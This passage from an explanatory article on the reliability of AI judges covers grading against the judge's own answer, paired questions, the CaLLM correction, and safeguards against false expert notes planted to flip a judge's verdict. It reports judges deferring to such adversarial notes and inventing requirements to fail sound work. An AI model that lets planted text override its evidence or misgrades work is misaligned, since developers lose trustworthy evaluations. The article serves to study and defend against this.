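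Using the judge's own answer as a reference tied its grading much more closely to its knowledge. Lin and colleagues measured the correlation between whether a judge answered a question correctly and whether it correctly graded a given answer to that question, controlling for whether the given answer was correct. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, this correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset. With the judge's own answer as the reference, it was above 0.5 in 22 of them. A higher correlation doesn't by itself mean better grading, because it would also rise if the judge began to misgrade answers to every question it couldn't answer. On MMLU Pro, the method beat ordinary reasoning only for judges that answered more than about half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues warn that this threshold will differ between datasets.

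A simple model shows why. Suppose that the judge passes an answer only if it matches its own, and that it is equally likely to know the answer whether the other model was right or wrong. If a is the judge's own accuracy, it accepts a share a of the correct answers. It accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake itself. If s is the chance that two wrong answers match, then:

true-positive rate = a

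true-negative rate = 1 − (1 − a)s

| Judge's own accuracy | Chance that two wrong answers match | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 80% | 94% | 13.3 |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 84% | 5.0 |
| 40% | 30% | 40% | 82% | 2.2 |
| 40% | 80% | 40% | 52% | 0.8 |

A judge that grades answers by comparing them with its own, and is right only 40% of the time, marks most correct answers as wrong. If it also tends to make the same mistakes as the model it is grading, a pass is slight evidence that the answer is wrong. A developer should therefore prefer a judge that makes few mistakes and whose mistakes differ from the model's. The figures are only illustrative, because real judges do not follow their own answers this strictly, and questions that are hard for one model are often hard for another.

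### Asking both questions

A developer can also ask the judge both whether an answer is true and whether it is untrue, and set aside the cases where it contradicts itself for a person to review. Hwang and colleagues measured contradictions to diagnose judges and did not test this remedy, but their results indicate how many cases would need review. GPT-5 contradicted itself on 2.1% of the toxicity cases and 10.7% of the jailbreak cases. For some models, the rate varies so much between tasks that a developer would need a trial run before relying on the method. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 4.3% of grammar cases but 70.9% of toxicity cases.

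Even when a judge rarely contradicts itself, its consistent verdicts may be wrong. Suppose a data migration keeps all 200 rows but cuts every address off after twenty characters, and the judge checks only the number of rows. It will say yes when asked whether the migration succeeded and no when asked whether it failed. The two answers agree because the judge made the same inadequate check both times.

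The method can catch wrong answers only when the judge contradicts itself. If 700 of 1,000 answers are correct, a judge with a true-positive rate of 96% and a true-negative rate of 25% passes 672 correct answers and 225 wrong ones. If it contradicts itself on 6% of answers, the developer sets aside 60. Even if all 60 were wrong answers that the judge would otherwise have passed, 165 of the remaining 837 passes would be wrong, or 20% instead of 25%. The developer would also have to double the number of questions and have someone review the 60 answers.

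### Correcting verdicts afterwards

The statistical correction for leniency adjusts only the average score, whereas CaLLM, a method published in October 2026, changes individual verdicts. *A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies it to judges that choose the better of two answers and state their confidence that the first is better. CaLLM compares this confidence with people's choices in a labelled set of comparisons and looks for groups in which the two systematically differ. For example, when the first answer is much longer, a judge might be 80% confident in it on average, although people prefer it only 60% of the time. CaLLM would then lower the judge's confidence in such cases.

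The method is meant to make confidence match people's choices within every group it can identify and at every level of confidence, which statisticians call multicalibration. The developer doesn't have to list the groups, because the method can search for them in numerical representations of the two answers. If the corrected confidence falls below 50%, the verdict changes. Suppose the judge chose the first answer, but the corrected figures give the second a 60% chance of being preferred. If those figures are accurate, switching raises the chance of a right verdict from 40% to 60%. In general, switching to an answer with corrected probability p raises that chance by 2p − 1. The paper proves that overall accuracy must rise if the average of these gains exceeds an allowance for the remaining calibration error.

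In tests on five collections of comparisons, CaLLM raised the judge's accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points. It also reduced the largest errors linked to answer order, answer length and the model family that wrote the answers by a median of 64%, 60% and 46%, respectively. The judge can't become more accurate just by being more suspicious of every answer, because it has to choose one of the two. But part of the gain may come from learning people's tastes directly from the answers, rather than from removing the judge's biases.

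These tests also measure accuracy by agreement with those tastes. The labels record which answer people preferred, so if raters favour a confident falsehood, CaLLM will move the judge towards it. Labels of factual correctness could in principle move it towards the truth, but someone would first have to check the facts, which is the work developers hoped the judge would do. The method also seems to need many labels. On the smallest collection, with 709 comparisons, it only matched the best rival method's accuracy.

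### Warnings and demands for evidence

Brown and colleagues tried four safeguards against their false expert notes, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The simplest was one line that warned that any earlier review or stated outcome might be unreliable or adversarial, and told the judge to reach its own conclusion from the evidence. Another was a checklist that had the judge work out the task's requirements and pass the run only if it could cite an observation supporting each one. They also wrote a short guide to careful judging based on the judge's past runs. The last safeguard was a second model call, without tools, that overturned a fail if the judge had not cited a specific failure it had observed.

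The likelihood ratio of a flip is a safeguard's helpful flip rate divided by its harmful flip rate. A ratio of 1 would mean that the judge was as likely to give up a correct verdict as a wrong one. The last two columns of the table apply the flip rates to two hypothetical situations. In one, the judge is right 75% of the time without a note, and every note contradicts it. In the other, the judge is right 85% of the time and receives the verdicts of an independent reviewer who is right 90% of the time.

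| Safeguard | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Ratio | Accuracy, contradicting notes | Accuracy, good reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No note at all* | | | | *75.0%* | *85.0%* |
| None | 18% | 30% | 1.7 | 69.0% | 87.5% |
| One-line warning | 5% | 12% | 2.4 | 74.3% | 86.2% |
| Guide to judging | 8% | 13% | 1.6 | 72.3% | 86.1% |
| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 86.2% |
| Check on fails | 16% | 29% | 1.8 | 70.3% | 87.6% |

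The warning protected best against contradicting notes and cost almost nothing. It also made the judge somewhat more selective about when to change its mind, although the ratio of 2.4 comes from small, rounded percentages. But no safeguard restored the judge's accuracy to its level without a note, and with a good reviewer, the warning would remove about half of the benefit. Brown and colleagues call their results an optimistic bound because they wrote the warning and the guide knowing what kind of note the judge would see.

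About a third of the helpful flips across all four judges came from better investigation. If that share holds for Sonnet, it accounts for about 10 of Sonnet's 30 percentage points. The 12% that remained after the warning could therefore be mostly these well-founded corrections, or it could equally be mostly lucky deference. Someone would have to classify the remaining flips by cause to find out.

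With contradicting notes, the evidence checklist would surprisingly leave the judge slightly less accurate than no safeguard. One case from the main experiment suggests why. An agent's answer named a Wikipedia page in a footnote but gave no link. Without a note, the judge decided that the footnote implied the address and passed the answer. With a note alleging failure, it decided that the footnote only described the page and failed the answer. The judge cited real evidence for both verdicts, so requiring citations would not have ruled out either one.

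In the other case, an agent had to write three distinct, non-empty macros for a text editor. The judge confirmed that the agent had done this and that the output was right. After reading a note alleging failure, however, it marked the work down because two of the macros were trivial, which the task didn't prohibit. When a checklist lets the judge derive the requirements, the judge can invent one like this. The check on fails doesn't fully prevent this, because a judge can justify a fail by citing a specific defect that doesn't matter. It also misses false passes, because it only examines fails.

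Warnings can also push judgements too far the other way. In an experiment by Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993), people first did a supposedly unrelated task that brought certain personality traits to mind. Their later judgements of a person moved towards those traits, but they moved away from them if the experimenters had reminded people of the task. According to *Reactance to Transgressors*, people who try to correct for a bias often overcorrect because they can't tell how large it is.

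A judge that becomes too suspicious of notes might abandon a correct verdict when a note agrees with it. Brown and colleagues' experiment included no such notes, so it could not detect this. But in Shah, Kakade and Patel's experiment, warning judges about an incomplete record led to more false alarms.

The evidence that remedies help judges tell true claims from false ones is stronger for those that give the judge new information or change what it looks for. A judge that knows the subject can find an error by working out its own answer, and a critic in a debate can point to an input that makes a program fail. CaLLM learns from labelled examples, though so far only about preferences. The opposites prompt helped models find true rules, but nobody has yet shown that it helps them judge finished work. Locked notes and paired questions have only made verdicts more stable or identified unstable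 ones.

The one-line warning falls between these groups. It would help the judge that counted 200 rows and then deferred to the expert, because its own conclusion was right. But if the migration had cut off the longest addresses, the warning would make the judge more likely to rely on its row count and dismiss a reviewer who had noticed the damage.
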